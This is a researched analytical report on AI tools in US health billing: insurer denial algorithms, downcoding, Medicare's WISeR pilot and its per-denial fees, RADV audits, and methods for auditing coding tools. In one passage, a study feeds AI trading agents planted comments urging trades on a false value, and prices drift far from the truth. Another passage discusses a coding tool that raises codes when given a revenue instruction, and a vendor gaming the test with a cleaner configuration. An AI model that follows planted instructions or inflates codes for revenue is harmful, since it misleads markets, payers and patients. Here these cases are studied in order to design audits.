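UnitedHealth says nH Predict guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures don't show how much of it the software caused or how many of the patients denied care needed it.

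Cigna's PxDx compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses Cigna accepts as reasons for it. Company doctors then sign off on rejecting claims that don't match. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the report, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it covers low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review doesn't keep anyone from getting care because it comes after treatment. But a patient can still end up with the bill. Even if PxDx isn't AI, the reported speed matters for AI tools because insurers often point to human review as a safeguard, and nobody can read a chart in 1.2 seconds.

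### Why overturned appeals reveal little about other denials

The 82 percent figure covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show that most denials are wrong, though critics often cite it as if it did. Of every 1,000 denials, 880 go unchallenged, about 98 are reversed and 22 are upheld. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if all the unchallenged denials were correct, to 98 percent, if none were.

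Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make denials look worse than they are. But sick people may give up on a strong case because they can't face the paperwork. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor adds a missing test result, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports nearly the opposite for denied claims in general. Fewer than 1 percent are appealed, and patients lose more than half of those appeals. The outcome depends on who appeals and what they appeal.

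A random sample of denials avoids this problem. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of such a sample, drawn from one week in June 2019, and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a serious error rate, but far below 82 percent. The review predates much of the current AI, so someone would need to repeat it to find out what the newer tools do.

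### Automatic downcoding

Some insurers now automatically lower the visit levels that doctors bill, a practice doctors call downcoding. The insurer still pays the claim, but for a level 3 visit when the doctor billed level 4. PHTI describes algorithms that flag unusually high levels that seem inconsistent with the documentation, and others that compare doctors with peers who have similar patients. Cigna announced a policy of this kind for level 4 and 5 visits, to start in October 2025. It said the policy was aimed at a small group of physicians who bill higher levels than their peers for routine conditions.

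Insurers say they are responding to "aggressive" coding by providers, and the UCSF results give them some support. They also can't afford to have a person read every note when a one-level difference is worth only about $50. But an unusual billing pattern is itself a proxy for a wrong code. Suppose one doctor specializes in frail patients and correctly bills level 5 for 30 of 100 visits. Another doctor bills level 5 for 15 of 100 visits, close to the local average, but should bill it for only 5. A comparison with peers flags the first doctor and misses the second, unless the insurer measures the patients' illness well. It also misses the increase if scribes raise everyone's levels together.

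Doctors often have little reason to appeal a small cut. If an appeal costs $25 in staff time and has an even chance of recovering $50, the doctor gains nothing on average. An insurer could therefore lower many correct codes and face few appeals.

Downcoding can also lower payments to doctors who never used AI, much as Dai and colleagues predicted for rate cuts. According to PHTI, these doctors more often work in small, rural or independent practices. Several insurers have paused, delayed or dropped downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding. PHTI says the effect on total costs is not yet known.

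### WISeR: a fee for each denial

Medicare began its own experiment on January 1, 2026, when CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers services in traditional Medicare that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask a technology contractor to approve a service in advance. If they don't, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS encourages contractors to use AI.

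Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor earns the following for each advance request that it denies:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area gets the service. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the contractor can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for contractors that earn at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for those that earn 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for the rest. When a contractor denies a claim after treatment, the formula uses the amount Medicare would have paid instead of the benchmark.

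With a benchmark of $800 and a discount of 5 percent, a denial earns a top-rated contractor $190 and a bottom-rated one $171. A contractor that fell from the top rating to the bottom could make up the lost income by issuing about 11 percent more denials, so the quality multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself.

The other safeguards matter more. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every denial and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like. The contractor pays for reviewing those resubmissions and can collect only one payment per patient and service, which it loses if an appeal succeeds or if it approves a resubmission within 120 days. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a contractor.

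These rules protect best against denials that somebody contests. If a contractor denies a request because the doctor left out a required detail, and the doctor gives up, the contractor can earn the same fee as for stopping a useless injection. CMS also requires contractors to educate doctors, but a contractor that teaches the criteria so well that doctors stop requesting unjustified injections earns nothing for the money Medicare saves.

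The fee can also give contractors a reason to exempt careful doctors from review. CMS requires contractors to exempt doctors who have submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90 percent approved, and contractors may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* puts the threshold at 80 percent in Washington, where Virtix is the contractor. At that approval rate, 100 requests would produce 20 denials, worth $3,800 to the contractor in the example above. PHTI estimates that each prior authorization request costs an insurer $40 to $50. If Virtix's costs are similar, reviewing those 100 requests would cost $4,000 to $5,000, so it would save money by exempting the doctor.

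### What WISeR has done so far

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states got epidural steroid injections 15 percent less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted services nearly 20 percent less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

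The raw changes below come from Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row are a useful check, because a general decline in the pilot states should have affected them too. They fell by about 7 percent relative to other states, a change that was not statistically significant. If it reflects a real difference in trends, the raw effect on the targeted services would be about 13 percent instead of 18 or 19. The counts also include patients outside Medicare, so if WISeR affected only people in traditional Medicare, the drop among them was larger than these figures show.

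Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't show how much of it was only postponed. The gap between the pilot states and the others narrowed in the second quarter, possibly because doctors had learned to document their requests or contractors were clearing a backlog.

There was a backlog. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters showing that CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for a decision was three days. CMS also told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval alone. Before WISeR, patients typically had the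 procedure itself within about two weeks.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a short start-up period and said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* says the company approves most properly documented cases quickly, often the same day.

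Counts of denials conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for the program's records, says two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials by two contractors, based on the same release of records. Neither count measures how many denials were wrong.

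The AI's effect is also hard to judge from the records. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. The early results therefore combine the effects of a new approval requirement, a rushed start and any effect of the AI, and nobody has separated them. CMS plans to monitor adverse events, hospitalizations and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ. Those data could help show whether patients lost care they needed.

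The program's future is uncertain. In May GAO decided that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the program, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The current stopgap funding law, which leaves WISeR running, expires on December 11.

### When both sides use similar models

Hospitals' tools push bills up and insurers' tools push them down, but their errors may not cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, based on AI agents that trade in simulated financial markets.

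They divide each agent's trades into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, for example by buying when the price is too low. The remainder covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel in a large market. If they are correlated, some of the error stays:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

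N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the formula, averaging eight models would reduce it to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if their errors were independent. The remainders were more correlated among more capable models, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. The link with capability is less certain than the statistics indicate, because the 21 pairs analyzed all came from the same seven models.

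In a simulated market, the more AI agents with accurate information there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Then every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the agents to trade on the lower value. In markets with only AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Because the comments told the agents how to trade, the result partly measures how well they follow a shared instruction. That is still relevant to billing, where one vendor's instructions can reach hundreds of hospitals.

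An appendix applies the framework to billing. The price corresponds to the general level of billing, and the true value to the level that accurate coding and valid denials would produce. A hospital's tool is corrective when it recovers a real diagnosis that nobody coded, and an insurer's tool is corrective when it rejects an unsupported one. The tools' other behavior includes exploiting vague rules and reacting to wording that has little to do with the patient's care. If many hospitals' tools share such a tendency, adding more hospitals won't average it out, and the same is true of insurers. Each side also changes the data the other's tools learn from. For example, when hospitals' tools exploit a vague rule, insurers' tools trained on those claims may learn to deny more claims, including correct ones.

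The appendix contains no billing data, so this is an argument rather than a measurement. The formula also assumes that the remainder averages zero over time. That suits errors that go up and down together, but it doesn't capture upcoding, which pushes steadily in one direction.

A market also has one price, while an insurer pays many separate bills. Suppose two hospitals should each receive $1 million. One bills that amount, but the other codes heavily and bills $1.2 million. If the insurer cuts both bills by about 9 percent, it pays the correct total of $2 million, but the heavy coder gets about $90,000 too much and the accurate one gets about $90,000 too little.

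### Who pays for the contest

Each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to PHTI. Three rounds cost them $180 to $240 together before the patient gets any treatment. AI can make each round cheaper, but it also makes another round easier to start. If it halves the cost per round and triples the number of rounds, the total cost rises by half. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars" of automated messages, and one provider complained that "Bots don't get tired of asking questions". These are anecdotes, but PHTI also found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included.

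UnitedHealth projects that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS. Both figures cover more than billing disputes, and a company's savings are not always savings for the health system. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on software that adds $5 million to its bills, and the insurer spends $1 million on software that cuts those bills by $4 million. Together they have spent $2 million on software, and the insurer pays the hospital $1 million more than before.

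Hospitals say they are losing this contest (Emerson, 2026), though coded severity is still rising in insurers' data. PHTI expects patients and employers to pay for much of the contest through out-of-pocket costs and premiums. Patients can also wait longer for treatment if a request goes back and forth.

Dropping the reviews could also raise spending. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, although patients may have needed some of the care it prevented. The insurers' association AHIP says its members are simplifying the process, according to Axios. More than 50 insurers pledged in June 2025 to require approval for fewer services and, by 2027, to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time. These changes would help less with disputed requests than with straightforward ones, because each insurer sets its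 own criteria for what is medically necessary. Of more than 5,000 procedure codes that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3 percent need it from all four.

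## Which audits can find codes the patient's condition does not support?

Auditors compare a code with other evidence, such as the doctor's note, a laboratory result or the codes of similar patients, and can catch only the errors that this evidence reveals. Suppose an insurer reports that a 74-year-old woman has heart failure. A coder who opens her chart can tell whether a doctor recorded the diagnosis. A cardiologist can tell whether her heart scan supports it. An analyst who has only claims data can tell whether the insurer reports heart failure unusually often, but not whether this woman has it.

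| Design | Evidence | Errors it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation check | Signed note | False diagnoses that the note states clearly | Routine in Medicare Advantage |
| Clinical validation | Test results, symptoms and treatment | False entries in the chart itself | In use, as in the insurer's maternity audit |
| Outlier screening | Claims | Errors that most institutions share | In use by insurers |
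| Blinded recoding | Note without its original code | A note that misdescribes the visit | Mostly a proposal for AI notes |
| Comparison with the recording | Audio of the visit | Anything nobody said aloud | Proposed |
| Test of the tool | Visits or charts with known answers | What staff do with the tool's output | Proposed |

### Which records to open

Audits that involve reading charts also need a way to choose the charts. Suppose a plan has 10,000 members with one coded diagnosis each. For 1,000 of them, the diagnosis is a type that is often wrong, such as an acute stroke coded at an office visit but not on any hospital claim. Thirty percent of those 1,000 codes lack support, compared with 3 percent of the other 9,000.

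A random sample of 200 members would contain about 11 unsupported codes, while a sample of 200 from the high-risk group would contain about 60. The high-risk sample would find far more money in unsupported codes per chart. But it gives no information about the 270 unsupported codes outside that group, and only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the rate for the whole plan, 5.7 percent.

CMS audits individual insurers and also estimates a national error rate. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure* puts improper payments at 6.09 percent of Medicare Advantage spending in 2023, or $23.67 billion. The net figure is $19.20 billion. If that is overpayments minus underpayments, Medicare paid about $21.4 billion too much and $2.2 billion too little. Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 0.22 percent of spending, so most of the errors had other causes.

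The $38 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding intensity in the same year differs from improper payments because it includes spending on conditions that patients do have. Mr. Smith's morbid obesity would count toward MedPAC's figure because traditional Medicare would probably not have recorded it. It would not count as an improper payment, because he has the condition and his chart mentions it. Even a perfect audit of unsupported codes would not reduce that part of the extra spending.

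### How a false diagnosis passes a documentation check

GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026) points out that improper payment reviews check whether certain documents are present but "are not designed to identify falsified documentation." An AI scribe can also produce inaccurate documentation that these reviews miss, even when no one has falsified anything.

Suppose a patient mentions that a doctor once called her heart "a bit weak", though her later scan and blood tests were normal. The scribe's draft lists chronic heart failure, describes it as stable and adds a plan to continue her current medication. Once her doctor signs it, the note has most of what a coder looks for: a named diagnosis, its status, a plan and a signature. If a hurried doctor had made the same mistake without the scribe, the note might have said only "heart weak?". That wording would have given auditors a clue that the diagnosis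 was unsupported, and the code would have failed the check.

Clinical validation would catch this error if the reviewer had the scan. The error would be harder to catch if the draft also reported breathlessness that the patient never mentioned, because symptoms are part of the evidence for heart failure. The reviewer would then be checking one part of the draft against another.

A recording of the visit, if one was kept, would show what the patient said. In the Healthcare Innovation interview, Trilliant's Allison Oakes agreed that recorded visits could make billing easier to audit. But a recording may miss signs the doctor noticed and didn't mention, such as swollen ankles, and the patient may be wrong about their own medical history.

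Retained drafts and edit logs would help an auditor find where an error was introduced. If heart failure is in the scribe's first draft but not in the recording, the scribe added it. If heart failure is missing from the draft and appears two days later, after the hospital's coding tool sent the doctor a query, the auditor should examine the coding tool. A log of suggestions that clinicians rejected would also help, because the signed note doesn't include them. And if a doctor signed 30 drafts after four seconds each, the auditor can tell from the log that the doctor barely reviewed them, although the drafts may still have been accurate.

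Blinded recoding tests only whether the note supports the code under the coding rules. An independent coder reads the note without seeing the original code, because someone who knows that the hospital billed level 4 may look for reasons to agree. Two coders should read each note, since even experts differ, as Oracle found when it developed ProFees.

To test an AI scribe this way, an auditor would mix notes written with and without it and count the errors in each direction. If 20 of 200 scribe notes are coded too high and 18 too low, the coding is inaccurate but not biased. If the counts are 30 and 8, and ordinary notes show no such gap, the scribe or the people using it are biased toward higher codes. AI notes may be easy to recognize by their style, so the coders should also guess which notes came from the scribe. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

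### Medicare's audits, step by step

CMS checks Medicare Advantage diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. Each one covers a contract, which is an agreement with an insurer that can include several plans. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) sets out the current procedure for 2024 payments, which depend on diagnoses from 2023:

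1. CMS lists the contract's members who stayed enrolled from January 2023 through January 2024 and had at least one diagnosis that affected payment. It leaves out some groups, such as hospice patients. Two prediction models then estimate how much an audit would lower each person's risk score. CMS keeps those who rank in the top quarter nationally on at least one model. This list is the sampling frame.
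2. CMS draws a simple random sample from the frame. The ten contracts with the largest frames get samples of 200 members. The rest get 100, 50 or 35, depending on the size of their frames.
3. The insurer has until February 5, 2027, to send medical records. It needs one valid record for each condition under audit and may send up to twice as many records as there are conditions. A valid record is legible, carries a clinician's signature and describes a face-to-face visit in 2023. Some video visits count.
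4. A certified coder reads each valid record and lists the diagnoses it supports. If the record fails to support a condition, a second coder reviews it. If the two disagree, there is a third and final review.
5. CMS recalculates each member's risk score from the confirmed diagnoses and compares the resulting payment with the original one.
6. CMS can then extrapolate, which means using the sample to estimate the overpayment for everyone in the frame.

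This audit checks documentation in a targeted sample. For 2018 and 2019 payments, CMS sampled from a narrower group, only the top tenth of members, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. If CMS trained its prediction models on the results of past audits, they will be good at finding the kinds of error coders have caught before but poor at finding well-documented false diagnoses.

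The insurer also chooses which records to send. If four doctors examined a member without mentioning heart failure and a fifth listed it, the fifth doctor's note can be enough for the code to pass. Laboratory reports on their own are not valid records, so the coder may never receive a blood test that contradicts the note. A health risk assessment can be a valid record, even though such assessments often add diagnoses that nobody treated that year.

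The order of the reviews also favors the insurer, because a second coder rechecks only the records that fail. Suppose each reviewer independently gets 5 percent of decisions wrong, in either direction. Then CMS would wrongly reject only about 0.5 percent of supported diagnoses but wrongly accept about 5.2 percent of unsupported ones. This imbalance may be reasonable if it avoids accusing insurers falsely, but it means the audits probably understate the error rate even by their own standard.

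RADV audit rules favor the government when an insurer has undercoded. If a coder finds a real condition that the insurer never submitted, the insurer usually gets no credit for it. The exception is a condition in the same family as one under audit, such as a more severe form of the same disease, which can offset an overpayment. An audit can never produce an extra payment. A RADV audit is therefore close to the reverse of an add-only review, because it removes codes without adding the missing ones. Its result doesn't measure the overall accuracy of the insurer's coding.

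### From 200 charts to $15 million

Suppose CMS samples 200 members from a frame of 50,000 and finds an average overpayment of $300. The standard deviation is $1,200, much larger than the average, because most members have no error and a few have expensive ones. The best estimate of the total overpayment across the frame is 50,000 × $300, or $15 million.

A different 200 members would have given a different average. The lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval is

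lower limit = mean − t × √[((N − n) / N) × (s² / n)]

N is the size of the frame, n is the size of the sample, and s is the standard deviation. The multiplier t is about 1.65 for a sample of 200. The margin is about $140, so the interval runs from $160 to $440 per member, or from about $8 million to $22 million for the whole frame.

An auditor could claim only the lower limit of $8 million. The insurer would then have only about a 5 percent chance of repaying more than it owes, but the government would typically give up about $7 million. CMS intends to use the lower limit only as a test. If it is above zero, the claim is the full estimate, so in this example CMS would seek $15 million. (CMS does the calculation in risk scores and converts the result to dollars with local payment rates.)

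Under this test, whether CMS extrapolates depends heavily on the sample size. For a small contract with 1,000 members in its frame, a sample of 35, and the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit is about −$37, so CMS would not extrapolate. It would collect $10,500 for the 35 sampled members instead of an estimated $300,000 for the whole frame. The small insurer would avoid extrapolation because CMS reviewed fewer of its charts, even though its coding is no better.

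The health department's inspector general runs separate audits and has extrapolated from samples in some of them. One found nearly $200 million in net overpayments on a Humana contract with about 485,000 members, or roughly $410 per member. Humana disputed the audit (AIS Health, *Humana Disputes OIG's Audit, Questions Use of Sampling*, 2021). Two more audits, of a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026).

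### Can CMS collect the larger sum?

The dispute over whether CMS may extrapolate, and on what terms, has lasted more than a decade. In 2012 CMS announced that it would recover extrapolated amounts, starting with payments for 2011. Its method included a deduction called the fee-for-service adjuster. Insurers wanted this deduction because CMS sets its prices from traditional Medicare claims that it has not checked against medical records, as the court explains in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*.

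To illustrate the insurers' argument, suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code but only 90 have diabetes, which costs $2,000 a year to treat. The average extra cost per code is $1,800, so Medicare pays private plans that amount for each code. A plan with the same error rate receives $180,000 for 100 codes, exactly what it costs to treat its 90 patients with diabetes. If an audit then removes the ten unsupported codes, the plan keeps only $162,000. The adjuster would let plans keep payments for unsupported codes up to the error rate in traditional Medicare.

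The argument is sound for a plan that otherwise codes like traditional Medicare. It is weaker for a plan that searches every chart, because the formula already pays such a plan more than the logic behind the prices justifies, as with Mr. Smith.

CMS (2023) dropped the adjuster in a rule that allowed any statistically valid method of sampling and extrapolation, and applied extrapolation to payments from 2018 onward. Healthcare Dive reported that the government expected to recover $4.7 billion over ten years. Humana sued in September 2023.

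In May 2025, while the case was pending, CMS announced plans to expand its audits to every eligible contract and quickly finish those for 2018 through 2024. According to *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a CMS memo to insurers (Ferraina, 2026), the agency had cut the time for sending records from five months to three but restored the five months after insurers objected. It kept a new limit of two records per condition, down from five.

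On September 25, 2025, a federal district court in Texas vacated the 2023 rule on procedural grounds, because the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the one CMS had proposed (Crowell & Moring, *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*). The court did not decide whether CMS may extrapolate or drop the adjuster, so advisers to insurers disagree about what the ruling permits. The consulting firm Milliman reads it as a return to the 2012 standard, with the adjuster. Groom Law Group takes a stricter view in the title of *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*.

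The government appealed in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for October 5, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled by early December. For now, CMS is designing its audits so that it could extrapolate later, but it plans to collect only the overpayments for the members it samples. In the example above, it would collect $60,000 instead of $15 million.

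The same gap exists nationally. The audits for 2019 covered about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group. Auditing that many contracts with the 2024 sample sizes would cover about 35,000 members. At $300 per member, CMS would collect around $11 million. Even at $3,000 per member, it would collect about $106 million, compared with the federal estimate of $17 billion in overpayments a year that Ferraina cites.

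CMS is also far behind. Its last significant recovery from these audits was for payments made in 2007. The completed audits for 2011 through 2013 found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent, and in January 2026 CMS said it would soon start to collect that money. It published results for 2014 and 2015 in March and began the audits for 2021 in May, according to CMS (2026). GAO found that CMS has no detailed plan to speed up the work, and the agency would not tell Healthcare Dive whether it had hired the extra staff it promised in 2025.

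### Ranking insurers by their willingness to game

CMS conducts so few audits that it matters which insurers it chooses. The simplest approach is to rank insurers by how many diagnoses they report, but this puts an insurer with very sick members near the top even if it codes honestly. Chang and colleagues propose estimating what each insurer would have reported for another insurer's members.

In their model, an insurer chooses the reported rate of a diagnosis that maximizes

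payoff = R(reported rate) − λ × c(reported rate − true rate)

R is the revenue, c is the penalty for moving away from the truth, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to inflate codes. Claims data alone can't determine λ.

But if two insurers had the same members, the one with the lower λ would always report more. In the earlier example, the first insurer adds 5 percentage points to its members' true rate, and the second adds 1.7 points to its members' true rate of 12 percent. With the second insurer's members, the first would report 17 percent, while the second reports about 14. Chang and colleagues prove that such comparisons rank insurers correctly even though each λ remains unknown.

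An analyst trains a model that uses a person's characteristics and insurer to predict whether they receive the diagnosis. The analyst then runs the model twice on one insurer's members, first with their actual insurer and then as if they belonged to a second insurer. The average difference between the predictions shows which insurer codes the diagnosis more often for similar people. The analyst repeats this for every pair of insurers to rank them.

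The proof needs strong assumptions. All insurers must face the same prices and the same cost of manipulation, apart from λ, and any manipulation must inflate diagnoses. The data must include every health difference that affects both which insurer people have and whether they get the diagnosis. Each type of person must also have some chance of being with any insurer, because otherwise the insurers can't be compared for that type of person.

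Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data designed to meet the causal assumptions. The goal was to find the five worst of 20 institutions. When the institutions' populations differed a lot, seven audits guided by the best causal method found 86 percent of the worst five on average, compared with 52 percent for a standard outlier detector. Ranking by reported diagnoses alone did worse than picking at random when the differences were greatest. When the populations were alike, the causal method had no advantage over the outlier detector.

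The test on real data is much less convincing. Private insurers' claims were not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each state as one institution. They ranked the states by how often people received a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, given their demographics and 2018 diagnoses. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state.

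Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the older evidence on pneumonia coding. But only one of the five was statistically significant, the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech providers that are for-profit, with a correlation of 0.29. With 104 independent statistics and no real relationships, chance would produce two or three significant positive correlations. The second strongest, the ratio of for-profit to nonprofit hospitals, narrowly missed significance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that differences in quality of care could explain the pattern.

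The choice of diagnosis is also a problem. MedPAC's findings suggest that private plans upgrade codes from uncomplicated diabetes to diabetes with complications. An institution that did this would report less uncomplicated diabetes and could therefore look unusually honest.

Even with better data, the method could also fail. An insurer whose doctors find more real diabetes looks the same as one that invents diabetes diagnoses. The method measures how sick members are partly by last year's diagnoses, so an insurer that has inflated its codes for years appears to have sicker members, which makes its current codes look justified. It also only ranks insurers against each other, so if they all buy the same AI coding tool and overreport by 3 points, the ranking doesn't change.

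For these reasons, the ranking is better for choosing whom to audit than for deciding who should pay. Chang and colleagues suggest running it alongside existing audits without acting on it at first. A payer could then check whether chart reviews find more unsupported codes at the institutions ranked near the top.

### Testing the tool itself

An auditor can also test the software directly. Oakes proposes that payers that suspect a problem with AI scribes examine what the models do and decide whether they agree with the resulting codes.

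The controlled tests described earlier run a tool on the same visits with and without a revenue instruction. Because AI models can give different answers to the same input, an auditor also needs to measure how much the codes vary without that instruction. Suppose the auditor runs 500 recorded visits through a scribe and coding tool twice with neutral instructions, and 11 codes go up and 12 go down between the runs. If adding a revenue instruction then raises 41 codes and lowers 9, the instruction has a clear effect, a net increase on 32 visits, or 6.4 percent.

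This would show that the tool responds to such an instruction, but not that any hospital uses one. To show that, the auditor needs the instructions, templates and thresholds the hospital runs, and should compare them with a neutral version. A vendor that knows about the test could also supply a cleaner configuration for it. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding the test visits unannounced to the hospital's ordinary queue and stopping the resulting claims before they are submitted.

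An auditor can also use planted charts with codes known to be missing or false, like those suggested earlier for buyers. Two physicians should agree on the right codes for each chart. Including near misses, such as a single low oxygen reading from a loose sensor, helps because a tool that adds too many codes is most likely to fail on them.

The results also make the tool's everyday logs easier to interpret. Suppose that over a month the tool adds 450 correct codes and deletes 15 false ones. That ratio of 30 to 1 could mean that the tool is better at finding missing codes, that the hospital had more of them, or both. If the planted charts show that the tool finds 90 percent of missing codes and 15 percent of false ones, the hospital started with about 500 missing codes and 100 false ones. Missing codes were five times as common as false ones, and the tool was six times as likely to find them.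 It left about 50 codes missing and 85 false ones on the bills. This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and someone has to check a sample of the tool's additions to confirm that they are correct.

Neither experiment covers what happens after the tool makes a suggestion. A hospital may submit accurate bills with a poor tool if its coders reject most bad suggestions, but it needs a much better tool if they accept everything. The auditor can measure the coders' effect by following the planted errors through to the final claim.

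CMS could use the same tests on its own software. It plans to buy an AI tool to help its coders review records faster, and says it will test the tool fully first and that human coders will make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. Planted charts would show whether the tool misses support for real diagnoses, which would hurt insurers, or accepts false ones. But if the tool only looks for "heart failure" in a signed note, it will speed up the documentation check and accept the same false but well-documented diagnoses.

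## Do audits, repayments and lawsuits change what institutions bill?

Hospitals change their behavior when Medicare audits them more, but the best evidence concerns unnecessary admissions. Much less is known about whether audits make codes more accurate. Lawsuits over codes have produced some very large settlements, but they are slow, and the government has to prove both that the codes were false and that somebody knew it.

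### What Medicare's recovery auditors achieved

In 2011 Medicare allowed its recovery auditors, contractors who keep a share of the money they reclaim, to challenge hospital stays as medically unnecessary. Four firms each covered one region of the country, and some audited far more than others. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) used the borders between these regions as a natural experiment.

The study compared 510 hospitals near a border with their neighbors on the other side, before and after 2011. In one case, the auditor in Oklahoma reviewed 1.44 percent of a hospital's admissions, while audit rates at hospitals across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. Because auditors might pick hospitals whose admissions were about to fall anyway, Shi used the audit rate at other hospitals in the same state instead of a hospital's own rate. That rate reflects how aggressive the auditor was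 in general.

Hospitals with a 2011 audit rate one percentage point higher had 1.9 percent fewer Medicare admissions in 2012. Stays of two days or less, which Medicare was most concerned about, fell by 4.6 percent. These short stays were still about 2 percent lower in 2015, after Medicare had cut back the audits. The estimates for total Medicare admissions in 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to show whether the overall drop lasted.

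The table shows Shi's estimates of how a one-percentage-point increase in auditing affected each hospital through 2015. The estimates come in two versions because Medicare later offered to return 68 percent of the disputed payments to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

| | Medicare returns 68% of reclaimed payments | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 | $88,000 |
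| Reclaimed payments that Medicare keeps | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings, including deterred admissions | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterred admissions | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Shi's estimate of total savings is probably too high because it is based on inpatient payments. A hospital that doesn't admit a patient can often bill for observation, an outpatient service, instead. Medicare pays two to three times as much for a short admission as for observation. If every deterred admission became an observation stay, the return in the first column would fall from $24 to between $13 and $17, which is still very good.

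Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011, but the increase lasted only about a year. Shi attributes much of it to one-time investments, such as software that checks whether an admission meets the payer's rules.

Shi tested whether patients suffered by using a 2013 rule that barred these auditors from challenging the necessity of any stay that spanned two midnights. Someone who reaches the emergency department at 11:30 p.m. crosses the second midnight after about 24 hours, while someone who arrives an hour later needs almost 48. Patients who arrived after midnight were therefore more likely to face an audit. In Florida, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit them and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the group whose chance of admission fell by a quarter.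 The Florida data don't include deaths, so this test could miss some harm.

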